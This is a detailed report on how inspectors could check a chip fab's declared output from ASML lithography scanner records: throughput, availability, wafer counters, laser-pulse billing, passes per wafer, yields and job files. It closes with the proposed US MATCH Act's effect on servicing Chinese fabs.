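A conference presentation by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, gives ASML's test conditions for the NXE:3800E. In the tests, the machine exposes 96 full fields per wafer at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Dose is the light energy that reaches the resist, and a layer that needs a higher dose takes longer to expose. The machine's collector, the mirror that gathers light from the tin plasma, is clean.

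If exposure takes up half the scanner's time on each wafer, doubling the dose would make each wafer take one and a half times as long, and the speed would fall from 230 wafers an hour to about 153.

ASML has also changed the dose at which it quotes speeds, from 20 millijoules to 30. That probably explains most of the gap between two published figures for the older NXE:3400C. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* gives it a peak speed of 175 wafers an hour, while Maas and colleagues list it at 135.

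Small lots also slow a scanner down. A lot is a batch of wafers, often 25, that travel through the fab together. At 230 wafers an hour, a lot of 25 takes about six and a half minutes. If changing the reticle and preparing for the next lot adds a minute, the average speed falls to about 199 wafers an hour. With lots of five, the same minute would reduce it to 130. A fab that makes many products in small quantities can therefore keep its scanners busy and still print far fewer wafers on each than a fab that makes a single product.

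Many scanner upgrades are now mainly software and take little machine time, according to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. They can make a scanner faster without anyone at the fab noticing much work on it, so the inspector needs the date of each software upgrade as well as the hardware changes.

### What the EUV fleet has achieved

Published figures for scanners in use are too old to show current performance. ASML doesn't appear to have released wafers per day or availability for its whole EUV fleet since the 2023 presentation. In 2022, an NXE:3600D, a model rated at 160 wafers an hour, exposed more than 3,000 wafers in one day, and one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. Running nonstop at its rated speed, it would have exposed 3,840 a day, so even in the record week the scanner reached only about three-quarters of its theoretical output.

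The average scanner exposed far fewer wafers than the busiest ones. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) shows how outsiders can estimate the average from ASML's cumulative totals, by dividing the wafers added in each period by the number of machines and days. Maas and colleagues' chart shows the total rising from 59 million wafers to 111 million during 2022, while the number of scanners shipped rose from 127 to 181. That works out at about 925 wafers a day for each scanner shipped. The figure is low partly because some of those scanners were still being set up and others were older, slower models. Fifty-one machines each exposed more than half a million wafers that year, or at least 1,370 a day.

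Availability figures are even sparser. AnandTech reported an average of about 75 percent for EUV in 2019, or 85 percent for customers who did without frequent updates. For the newest machines, *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026) gives 80 percent availability and a total of more than 500,000 wafers, but it is an AI-generated summary of an earnings call. In ASML's own interview about the same results, chief executive Christophe Fouquet mentions only "better availability data", without a number.

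A catalogue entry on eTesters, apparently copied from undated ASML text, lists output of more than 6,000 wafers a day for immersion scanners. That averages more than 250 an hour around the clock, so the figure probably describes the best machines on good days.

### How the invented fab makes 600,000 passes

Each of the invented fab's ten EUV scanners exposes 2,000 wafers a day, a demanding pace by 2022 standards but plausible for newer machines. Over 30 days, the scanners make 10 × 2,000 × 30 = 600,000 passes, which matches the fab's declared figure.

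Suppose each scanner is fit to run for 20 hours a day and productive for 16 of them, at an actual speed of 125 wafers an hour. Availability is then 83.3 percent and utilisation 80 percent:

10 scanners × 125 wafers per hour × 720 hours × 0.833 × 0.80 = 600,000 passes

An inspector who instead used the rated 230 wafers an hour would calculate 1,104,000 passes. The fab would then appear to be hiding almost half its production, even though its declaration was accurate.

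An error in availability changes the estimate by the same percentage. If the inspector's figure is 10 percent too high, at 22 available hours a day instead of 20, the estimate rises to 660,000 passes. An error of ten percentage points, from 83.3 to 93.3 percent, would raise it to 672,000.

The invented fab's secret production is also 60,000 passes. A 10 percent error in availability could therefore hide that production, or make an honest fab appear to have some. To make the extra passes at the same speed, each scanner would have to run only 96 more minutes a day, and it is already available for four hours a day when it does no production work.

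Errors of definition are particularly troublesome because they affect every machine in the same direction. If the inspector's availability figures were wrong by about 10 percent at random, much of the error would cancel across ten scanners, leaving about 3 percent. If the fab reported operational availability and the inspector applied it to all the hours in the month, none of the error would cancel, and the estimate would be about 626,000.

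A similar mistake is possible with utilisation. E10 defines it as a share of all hours, or of all hours except non-scheduled ones, rather than of available hours. As a share of all hours, the invented fab's utilisation is 66.7 percent. An inspector who multiplied that by availability would subtract the downtime twice and get 500,000 passes.

An inspector can use the formula to reject an impossible declaration, but it can't reliably detect one falsified by 10 percent. To catch that, an inspector needs evidence of how heavily the scanners ran, either from the machines or from ASML's dealings with the fab. From most to least direct, this evidence is the scanner's own wafer counter, light-source pulses, worn parts, service hours and service revenue.

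### The scanner's wafer counter

A scanner's software handles wafers one at a time, so it can easily keep a running total of passes. An inspector would read the total at the start and end of a month and subtract. If the fab declares 60,000 passes for each of the ten scanners but each counter rises by 66,000, the fab has to explain the difference. Some of the extra passes might come from test wafers, or from wafers that the fab had to strip and expose again after a mistake.

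ASML has evidently had counts of this kind. It needed totals for individual scanners to plot the best daily output of a single machine and to report that 51 machines passed half a million wafers in 2022. ASML's engineer didn't mention wafer counts in the talk about the remote connection, so these figures are stronger evidence than anything in that talk. But Maas and colleagues don't say how ASML obtained the totals, and customers may have sent some in separately.

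Both sides have a reason to keep such counts for reliability work. One of E10's measures is the average number of cycles between failures, which requires counting cycles. But if the count stays inside the fab, trusting it means trusting the people who control the computer. An inspector would have to check that nobody had reset the counter or replaced the unit that stores it.

### Pulses of light and the bills for them

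A DUV scanner's light comes from a laser that fires thousands of short pulses a second. The laser has its own maker, its own monitoring and sometimes its own service contract, so its pulse count gives an inspector a second measure of how heavily the scanner runs.

Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes many of these lasers. Its OnPulse programme charged chipmakers by the number of pulses they used, and Cymer booked the revenue each month from that number, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2011, the annual report it filed with US regulators. The contracts covered replacement parts, on-site engineers and continuous monitoring. They applied to more than 65 percent of Cymer's active production light sources, and the ten largest chipmakers had all adopted them.

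The programme continued after the takeover. Photonics Online (2015) describes OnPulse costs that "scale directly with wafer production". ASML may have changed the terms since then, so an inspectorate would need to see a current contract.

An inspector needs to know how many pulses one pass takes to convert pulses into passes. Suppose an immersion scanner's laser fires 6,000 times a second and the scanner needs light for eight seconds per wafer. Each pass then takes 48,000 pulses, and a monthly bill for 4.8 billion pulses corresponds to 100,000 passes. The number of pulses per pass changes with the dose and the exposed area, and the laser also fires during tests. An inspector could measure the number per pass by watching the scanner expose a few lots of each product.

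Cymer has also sold a tool called SmartPulse that records the laser's performance field by field, according to Photonics Online. If the fab has it, an inspector could count exposed fields instead of pulses. A product with 96 fields per wafer should produce 9.6 million field records for every 100,000 passes, whatever the dose.

Cymer's records could also cover machines that ASML didn't build. In 2011 Cymer supplied lasers to Nikon and Canon, ASML's Japanese competitors. But some scanners use lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese rival of Cymer, and ASML would have no pulse bills for those.

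It is less clear whether ASML charges for EUV service by use. Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* describes a purchase price that depends on a machine's productivity, but a chipmaker pays that price however much it uses the machine. ASML's *Annual Report 2024* attributes part of that year's growth in service sales to higher utilisation at certain customers. A fee per wafer could explain this, but so could busier machines needing more paid repairs.

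EUV light sources fire in pulses that someone could count. ASML says the latest commercial sources fire 60,000 pulses a second. At 230 wafers an hour, that would be about 940,000 pulses per wafer if the source fired all the time.

### Why a bill is better evidence than a log

When a bill depends on a count, ASML loses money if the count is too low and the fab loses money if it is too high, so both have reason to check it every month. The count also goes into both companies' accounts, where auditors may look at it and where changing it later is difficult. If a diagnostic log misses a day, by contrast, the engineer may not notice, and neither company loses money.

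If the invented fab paid a fee for each EUV pass, it would have to hide its 60,000 extra passes from ASML as well as from the inspectorate. ASML would lose about 9 percent of what the fab owed it each month. The fab would save that money, so the safeguard depends entirely on ASML wanting to be paid. If ASML could tell from the scanner's faults and parts orders that the fab was using it more than it was paying for, ASML would have a commercial reason to complain.

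If ASML bases its bill on the same counter that feeds the log, a fab could falsify both by tampering with that counter. A state could also pay ASML's local staff to ignore tampering, or have its fabs switch to contracts with a fixed yearly fee, so that the bill no longer depends on how heavily the scanners run.

The inspector needs the pulse count itself, because what a fab pays can mislead. *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources*, in Laser Focus World, mentions a guarantee that the cost per pulse would fall every year. Under such a contract, a fab could use more pulses than the year before and pay the same.

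### Worn parts, service hours and revenue

Parts that wear out with use offer a cruder check, but one that is harder to falsify by editing data. In a DUV laser, these include the discharge chamber, which produces the light, and some of the optics. Cymer based the warranty for some types of part on use instead of time, which requires a usage figure for each part. Its customers also returned worn-out modules for a discount on new ones, so an inspector might be able to examine the old parts.

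Wear is too slow and irregular to check a scanner's use in a single month. Suppose a chamber lasts 40 billion pulses. A scanner that uses 4.8 billion a month would need a new one after a little over eight months, and a scanner working 10 percent harder would need it about three weeks sooner. Ordinary differences between chambers could easily hide that gap. The pattern would be clearer over several years and dozens of lasers, if the parts hadn't changed. But Cymer kept extending their life, and in 2011 it was selling a control system designed to double the life of the laser gas. A fab that installed it would buy much less gas without printing fewer wafers.

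Service hours are weaker evidence because they depend more on faults than on use, but they are still useful for checking availability. If the fab declares that a scanner was down for 90 hours and the work orders account for only 20, the inspector should ask what happened in the other 70.

Service revenue comes last because it reflects too many things besides scanner use. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* shows service and upgrade sales rising by 26.2 percent, partly because of the NXE:3800E upgrades. In the second quarter of 2026, these sales were €2.8 billion, €300 million more than expected, and ASML (2026) again credited upgrades. ASML expects them to grow by around 50 percent for the whole year, but that doesn't imply an equal rise in scanner use.

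For now, the state of the market is a better guide to how heavily scanners run than ASML's revenue is. ASML's customers expect demand for chips to exceed supply until at least 2028, so a commercial fab with working EUV scanners has a strong reason to keep them running. If a fab declared in 2026 that its scanners were on standby for a third of the month, an inspector should ask why, though the same declaration would be unremarkable in a slump.

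## Checking what the scanners produce

Suppose the counters agree with the declaration, and an inspector accepts that the invented fab made 600,000 EUV passes in the month. The inspector should then be able to calculate the last two lines of the model declaration, wafer starts and finished chips, from that number with one division and two multiplications. Each step needs a figure that depends on what the fab makes.

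### Passes per wafer

wafers = exposure passes ÷ passes per wafer

At the declared 20 passes per wafer, 600,000 passes give 30,000 wafers. If each wafer actually took 15 passes, the total would be 40,000 wafers, and if each took 25, it would be 24,000.

Real processes differ by much more than that. According to van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*, TSMC used EUV for up to four layers in N7+, its first EUV process, and up to 14 in N5, its five-nanometre process. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives counts for two later TSMC processes, and TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) relays a Korean report on Samsung. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (2024), by ASML's finance chief, Dassen, gives the company's own 2025 averages for advanced logic (processors made at seven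 nanometres and below) and DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working memory.

| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Source | Wafers from 600,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | Up to 4 | van Gerven | At least 150,000 |
| DRAM, 2025 average | 5 | Dassen | 120,000 |
| TSMC N5 | Up to 14 | van Gerven | At least 42,900 |
| TSMC N3E | 19 | Patel and Ahmad | 31,600 |
| Advanced logic, 2025 average | 19 to 21 | Dassen | 28,600 to 31,600 |
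| Samsung three-nanometre | 20 | TrendForce | 30,000 |
| TSMC N3B | 25 | Patel and Ahmad | 24,000 |

A trade name such as "three-nanometre" doesn't tell an inspector how many EUV passes each wafer needs. N3B and N3E are both three-nanometre processes, yet the same number of passes would produce almost a third more wafers on N3E. Patel and Ahmad explain that N3B prints some layers with two or more EUV passes where N3E needs one. They name six such layers, which fits the drop from 25 "EUV layers" on N3B to 19 on N3E, though the TSMC statement they quote mentions only three. The trade press therefore probably uses "EUV layers" to mean passes, but an inspector would have to ask.

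Outsiders also revise their estimates. An older article in the same newsletter, SemiAnalysis, gave a forecast of 30 to 35 EUV passes per three-nanometre wafer and put the output of a fab with ten EUV machines at no more than about 15,000 wafers a month. The invented fab also has ten machines but declares twice that output.

ASML's average for logic happens to match the invented fab's 20 passes, but an inspector shouldn't apply it to a real fab. In the companion presentation *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, Harchandani (2024) puts demand in 2025 at 0.7 million wafer starts a month for advanced logic and 1.7 million for DRAM. If every one of those wafers took the average number of EUV passes, the world's scanners would have to make about 22.5 million passes a month. That is almost 2,400 a day for each of the 314 machines ASML counted in 2026, more than twice the fleet's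 average in 2022. The averages probably leave out the many wafers that need no EUV.

The figures also go out of date. Dassen expects advanced logic to use 25 to 30 EUV exposures by 2030 and DRAM to use 7 to 10, and ASML said at its press conference on fourth-quarter 2025 results that its key customers were already using more EUV layers. The inspector needs the current month's number for the specific fab and process, which can be found in the process flow, the fab's own list of every step a wafer goes through.

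### One product, two kinds of EUV scanner

ASML's latest EUV scanners, the High NA EXE models, have a numerical aperture of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for the standard scanners. According to Storms (2025), the finest patterns in logic and DRAM are getting too small for the standard scanner to print in a single exposure. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel has found High NA can replace three exposures with one.

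The two kinds of scanner can also work on the same product. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both and is selling some processors made partly with High NA, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Suppose one layer takes three passes on a standard scanner or one on a High NA machine. A wafer that needs 20 passes by the first route needs 18 by the second, so the inspector has to know how many wafers took each route.

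ASML's forecasts count each High NA exposure as two ordinary ones, so they can overstate how many passes a wafer makes through the scanners. If a forecast of 25 exposures per wafer includes four High NA exposures, the wafer makes 17 standard passes and four High NA passes, or 21 in all. An inspector who divided the scanners' total count by 25 would underestimate the number of wafers by 16 percent.

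### When immersion passes replace EUV

Immersion scanners still print most of the layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. In a fab without EUV, they must also print the finest layers.

The pitch of the metal lines gives a lower limit on the number of immersion passes needed to make them. The finest lines in N5 repeat every 28 nanometres, according to Patel and Ahmad, which is a half-pitch of 14 nanometres. Immersion scanners are limited to a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, roughly 2.6 times as large, so a fab that split the pattern would need at least three passes. A fab that multiplied the lines with deposited films would print them once and use further passes to cut them into separate wires. Other machines handle the films and the etching, so a count of passes wouldn't show which method the fab had chosen.

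Published counts of immersion passes for a whole process are much scarcer than counts for EUV, and the range of possible counts is wider. Suppose a chip has ten layers that are too fine for a single immersion pass. Those layers take 20 passes per wafer at two passes each, or 40 at four. If a fab's scanners made 600,000 passes on those layers, the fab processed 30,000 wafers in the first case and 15,000 in the second.

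### Passes that don't add a wafer

A scanner sometimes makes two passes for one step. After developing the resist, the fab measures whether the pattern has the right width and lines up with the layer below. If it doesn't, the fab can strip the resist and expose the wafer again, which the industry calls rework.

Other passes go to wafers that nobody will sell. Engineers use test wafers to try out a recipe or check the scanner after a repair. They run monitor wafers regularly to check whether the process is drifting, and the fab can clean and reuse these wafers. A fab may also discard a damaged product wafer after ten of its 20 EUV passes.

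If 2 percent of the 600,000 passes were rework and 3 percent were on test and monitor wafers, 570,000 would remain for production. At 20 passes each, that makes 28,500 wafers instead of 30,000. The scanner's records could identify most of the non-production passes, since rework puts the same lot through the same layer twice and test wafers usually have their own recipes.

Rework is also an obvious innocent explanation for an excess, but the invented fab would need a rework rate of 10 percent to account for its 60,000 extra passes. Repeating one pass in ten would be a serious production problem, and ASML's engineers would very likely have heard about it, so the inspector should look for it in the service file.

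Timing also causes errors, because a wafer spends months in the fab and many of the passes in June belong to wafers started in April or May. If a fab raised its wafer starts from 20,000 to 30,000 in June, the passes for that month would total fewer than 600,000 even though the declaration was true. The inspector should compare passes with starts over at least two or three quarters, or ask how many wafers were in progress at the beginning and end of the period.

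### From wafers to working chips

A die is a single chip before packaging. The number that fit on a wafer depends mainly on their area, and a common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the round edge.

Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator made on a version of TSMC's five-nanometre process, has a die of 814 square millimetres. The formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies, on a 300-millimetre wafer. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators use dies about as large as the scanner's field allows. A die that filled the whole 858-square-millimetre field would give about 60 per wafer, so 60 is a reasonable round number for large accelerators.

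An inspector shouldn't use the number of exposed fields instead. ASML's speed tests assume 96 fields per wafer, but more than a third of those extend past the wafer's edge and can't hold a complete die of this size. Fabs often expose them anyway because doing so improves the dies next to them.

The invented fab's 30,000 wafers carry 1.8 million dies, at 60 dies per wafer. Yield is the share of dies that work, so the fab produces 0.9 million good dies at a 50 percent yield and 1.26 million at 70 percent.

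Chipmakers keep their yields secret, and a figure for one product can mislead about another. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−S × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An H100-sized die yields 50 percent at a D of about 0.085 and 70 percent at about 0.044, so a fab would have to roughly halve its defects to get from one yield to the other. At the higher defect rate, a phone processor of one square centimetre would already yield 92 percent, so a fab making both chips could honestly report yields of 50 and 92 percent for the same month.

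The model is too strict for accelerators, because a defect doesn't always ruin the die. Nvidia sells the H100 with no more than 132 of the die's 144 processor blocks switched on, so it can still use a die with a few faulty blocks. A declaration has to define a good die and specify whether it counts dies or finished products. Blackwell accelerators have two dies in each package, so 0.9 million good dies would make at most 450,000 accelerators.

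If the inspector knows only that the fab needs between 15 and 25 passes per wafer and that its yield is between 50 and 70 percent, the 600,000 passes could correspond to between 0.72 million and 1.68 million good dies. Knowing that the process takes 20 passes narrows the range to 0.9 million to 1.26 million.

The undeclared 60,000 passes would produce 3,000 wafers and between 90,000 and 126,000 good dies. The uncertainty from yield alone is about three times as large, so a count of finished chips is unlikely to expose the undeclared passes unless the inspector also has the fab's test results. The declared number of wafer starts is a better figure to check against scanner records.

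### The instructions for a pass

The arithmetic so far assumes that the invented fab makes accelerators. A scanner needs a lot of information to expose a wafer, but most of it describes geometry.

Universities that run older ASML machines publish operating instructions that show what goes into a job, the file of instructions for the machine. UCSB Nanofab's *ASML System Programming* says jobs contain all the layout, process and mask image information for the full process. RIT's *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* lists the information an operator needs before writing one, including the size of the image, the step from one image to the next, the number of layers and the position of the alignment marks. *ASML JobCreator*, a script that generates such files, also lets the user set the dose. Modern scanners need at least this much information.

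| Information | Why the scanner needs it | What an inspector might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reticle identifier | To load the right mask | Which passes belong to the same product, if the fab explains its codes |
| Field size and layout | To place each exposure on the wafer | The largest size the die could be |
| Dose | To expose the resist correctly | Very little about the product, since dose depends on the resist and the layer |
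| Alignment recipe | To find the marks left by earlier layers | Roughly which step the wafer has reached |

ASML's *Reticle Design Manual*, which covers TWINSCAN and older machines, sets aside areas of the reticle, or mask, for an identification code. The code identifies only the mask, so someone still has to say which chip the mask is for.

The scanner doesn't need data on the chip's function, the customer's name, the yield or the type of packaging, because none of these changes the exposure. The fab measures yield mostly by testing finished wafers, after their last exposure. A fab may put a product code in a job's name, but it doesn't have to choose a name that an outsider would understand.

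### Telling an accelerator from a phone chip

Memory is the easiest product to recognise. A DRAM wafer makes about five EUV passes and an advanced logic wafer about 20, so inspectors should be able to tell them apart by counting how often a lot returns to the EUV scanners, even without job names.

Die size roughly distinguishes one kind of logic chip from another. A large accelerator fills almost the whole exposure field, so each exposure prints one die, whereas around eight phone processors of about 100 square millimetres each fit in the same field. RIT's instructions for the older machines list the number of dies per image among the things an operator must know, so a job file may state it directly.

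Identifying AI chips by die size would produce mistakes in both directions. Some server processors and network switch chips are large enough to be mistaken for AI accelerators. AMD's MI300X is an AI accelerator, but its eight compute dies measure only about 115 square millimetres each, so they would look like phone chips. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to separate AI chips from others much as US export controls do. Those controls rely largely on computing performance, which doesn't appear in a scanner job.

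Memory for AI poses a similar problem, because the scanner jobs for high-bandwidth memory dies may differ from those for ordinary DRAM only in layout. Each Blackwell GPU has eight stacks of this memory. Harchandani estimates that AI servers alone could need about a million DRAM wafer starts a month by 2030, some of them for high-bandwidth memory.

An inspector could get much further by connecting the reticle identifier to an actual chip. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to confirm that they contain whatever control mechanisms an agreement requires. The same sample could identify the product:

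1. The fab declares which set of reticles belongs to which chip.
2. The inspector picks a lot and looks up the reticles that the scanners have used on it.
3. A laboratory compares the pattern on one of its wafers with the declared design, or with a finished chip bought on the market.
4. If they match, the inspector can attribute every other pass with those reticles to that chip.

This would split a total of 600,000 passes by product. It doesn't depend on size, so it would work for the MI300X as well as the H100. The fab would have to declare duplicate reticles, which it may need for a high-volume product, and the inspector would have to repeat the comparison whenever the fab replaced a set.

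### Whether ASML holds any of this

ASML probably doesn't receive the job records routinely, so the fab's host computer is again the better place to look. HGP Auction's *ASML 1250B Spec Sheet* lists automatic job downloading and remote control by the host among the options on an old ASML scanner. A host using those options would choose each job and have a record of the choice. ASML might see a reticle identifier in an error log, but such fragments wouldn't be enough to reconstruct a month's production.

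ASML also sells equipment and software that measure the printed wafer and help correct it. This business holds more detailed information than scanner maintenance does. Pieters (2024), in *Holistic Lithography Solutions and business opportunity*, says ASML had shipped more than 1,000 YieldStar systems, which check how well the layers line up. Fabs measured about 800 points per lot in 2010, and ASML expects 14,000 in 2030. If a fab measures every lot after a given layer, an inspector can check the scanner's lot count against the YieldStar records.

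ASML's electron-beam inspection machines come closer to measuring yield, because some of them can find broken connections and short circuits inside the chip. According to Pieters, a single-beam machine inspects only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the wafer, and a newer multi-beam machine inspects 1 to 2 percent. An inspector could use the results to judge whether a claimed yield was plausible, but not to calculate the number of good dies.

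Computational lithography is the product that deals most directly with the chip's design. This software adjusts the pattern on the reticle so that it prints correctly. Li (2025), in *Unlocking the next wave of accelerated innovation by AI*, describes models meant to work on full chips and trained partly on measurements from real wafers. A complete layout could reveal an accelerator's large blocks of repeated computing units, or the even more regular cells of a memory chip.

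Neither Pieters nor Li says who holds the data. Chipmakers normally run such software on their own computers, since the layouts are among their most valuable secrets, and the measuring machines are inside the fabs. But ASML sees some results. Pieters credits the data on one slide to an SK Hynix employee and shows measurements from an unnamed customer on another, which suggests that TSMC's apparent sharing of data at Fab 15B was not unusual. An ASML team that worked on a problem might therefore have parts of a layout, or measurements from a few hundred wafers, in its files. An inspector could use these to confirm that a fab had made a certain product at a certain time, but would need the fab's job records to find out how much it had made.

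## China's DUV machines and the effect of a service ban

Most of these checks depend on ASML still working inside the fab. That could soon change in China, where an inspectorate would most want ASML's records. Chinese fabs have hundreds of ASML's DUV scanners and use some of them to make AI chips. The US Congress is considering a bill that could stop ASML from servicing these scanners.

### What the figure of 300 covers

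IO+, summarising Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least 340 machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

Neither article names the models, but the figure of 340 almost certainly covers only immersion scanners. ASML sold 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024, and China accounted for about 40 percent of its equipment sales that year. If China took the same share of the machines, it added about 150 in 2024 alone, so 340 would be far too low a total for all types of DUV. The figure also nearly matches the Washington think tank's count of 343, which is explicitly a count of immersion scanners.

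The price per machine is also consistent with immersion scanners. If the fleet more than doubled to 340, Chinese fabs added at least 170 machines. Spending $13 billion on 170 machines works out to about $76 million each, which is plausible for an immersion scanner but much too expensive for a simpler DUV machine. These figures may all come from the same research, though, so they don't necessarily confirm each other.

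The Netherlands has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion models since September 2023, so the machines that Chinese fabs have bought since 2024 are probably mostly older designs, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. China also has some newer scanners that ASML delivered before the rule took effect. An inspector would want to know exactly how many of each model China has, because newer models are faster and align layers more precisely. ASML has these figures, but the House committee published only totals by class of machine.

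### AI chips without EUV

SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it prints the finest layers in several immersion passes, which makes it harder to work out the number of wafers from a count of passes.

The yield is also lower. Industry insiders told the newspaper that only about 40 percent of the chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80 percent. Suppose an inspector establishes that a Chinese fab finished 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each. The fab would have 480,000 good dies at the usual yield but only 240,000 at 40 percent.

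David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. If he is right, the number of passes per wafer at their fabs may change less from year to year than at TSMC, so an inspector could rely on a measured figure for longer.

Most of the machines may have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and its memory makers also use immersion scanners. The total of 340 is therefore a poor guide to China's AI chip output unless the inspector knows which fabs have the machines.

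### Who may service which machine

ASML can still service scanners in China, but the rules depend on the model, the fab and the origin of the parts.

The Dutch rules mainly concern exports. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i exports from the US government, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes the new bill. ASML has also needed Dutch licences for some repairs and spare parts in China. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of these licences lapse at the end of the year.

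Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence, with some exceptions, for American parts or staff to support advanced chipmaking in China. In December 2024 the US government extended its controls to foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology, but it exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan. ASML could therefore do some work that an American competitor could not.

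The Dutch cabinet doesn't publicly discuss individual companies, so outsiders can't easily tell which fabs ASML's engineers are allowed to visit. ASML's service revenue in China, usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion according to IO+, suggests that they still visit many. They probably have the easiest access to foreign-owned fabs and to Chinese fabs that make older chips. The SMIC plants that make Ascend processors would matter most to an AI inspectorate, but access to them is likely to be hardest. An inspector who finds few service records from such a plant should check whether ASML had a licence to work there before drawing conclusions.

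It is also uncertain how many scanners in China have a remote connection to ASML. The secureWISE network may well reach some Chinese fabs, but a fab can have a secureWISE server without connecting its ASML scanners to it. A Chinese chipmaker that expects further sanctions has good reason to refuse a connection, since it can also carry commands. The network's owner is American, so US rules could apply to it even if the Netherlands did nothing. An inspectorate would have to ask ASML for a list of connected machines.

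### What the MATCH Act would do

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the US House of Representatives. It would give allied countries that make chip equipment a deadline to match American restrictions on China. If they missed it, the US government would apply its own rules to their machines, on the grounds that the machines contain American parts or depend on American technology. Any amount of American content would be enough for the rules to apply.

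A few weeks later the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee considered a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee approved an amended version 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The U.S. Senate has its own bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

| | House bill as introduced | Text offered in committee | Senate bill as introduced |
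|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing at the listed Chinese fabs | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it | Licence required, with no stated policy of refusal | Licence required, with a policy of refusing it |

The press usually quotes 150 days, which is correct only for the Senate bill and the original House bill.

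Both House texts define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and troubleshooting, "whether in-person or remote". An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who read the error log of a scanner in China to find a fault would be servicing that scanner.

The stricter versions of the bill appear to go further than the service ban at designated fabs that summaries tend to describe. They also call for countrywide controls on key equipment, including its servicing, so ASML might have to stop work on immersion scanners at nearly every Chinese-owned fab, even those that make only older chips. The House texts largely spare existing foreign-owned fabs in China, so ASML would keep some presence there.

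### The defence bill

The sponsors want to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Amuse on X describes a Senate amendment that keeps the 150-day deadline and the possible 90-day extension. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on 12 November the chairmen of three House committees jointly called on Congress to pass the act this way, and that on 25 November a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, said she expected the defence bill to include it.

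Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His backing matters because the Senate sent the MATCH Act to his committee. The White House had reportedly asked for a narrower act covering only equipment for advanced chips.

Congress had not yet adopted the act in early December, according to UA.News' *EU criticizes US bill on control of European chip exports*. If it became law on 20 December, the deadline for allies would fall between 19 May and 16 October 2027, depending on the version of the act and any extension.

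### The case for the ban and the case against it

Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, argues in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership* that China uses American and allied equipment to modernise its military and pursue dominance in AI. Five large equipment makers, three of them American, raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. The sponsors also object that American and allied rules differ, and Ricketts complains that American firms are losing Chinese sales to foreign rivals. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would close the gap between the allies' rules.

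John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. ASML's finance chief, Dassen, uses the same prospect to argue against the bill, saying that tighter restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. China has already started developing it, but a ban would take away the alternative of relying on ASML.

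The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. Trade minister Sjoerdsma has said the Netherlands cannot accept the Match Act taking effect, according to Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*. The government would rather decide on licences case by case. Amuse on X says it will ask the US administration not to enforce the act if it passes.

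A full servicing ban could also cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to a warning that IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributes to Dassen. On 2025 revenue, that would be almost €5 billion, several times what ASML is thought to earn from service in China, so Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines.

None of these arguments is about verification, but a strict service ban would remove the engineers best placed to do the fab inspections that the House committee recommended.

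### What would disappear from the record

A service ban would end engineers' reports, parts orders and remote data at about the same time, so an inspector could no longer check one against another.

The bill would also restrict American and Japanese equipment makers, so an inspectorate couldn't simply turn to the companies that service the etching and deposition machines in the same building.

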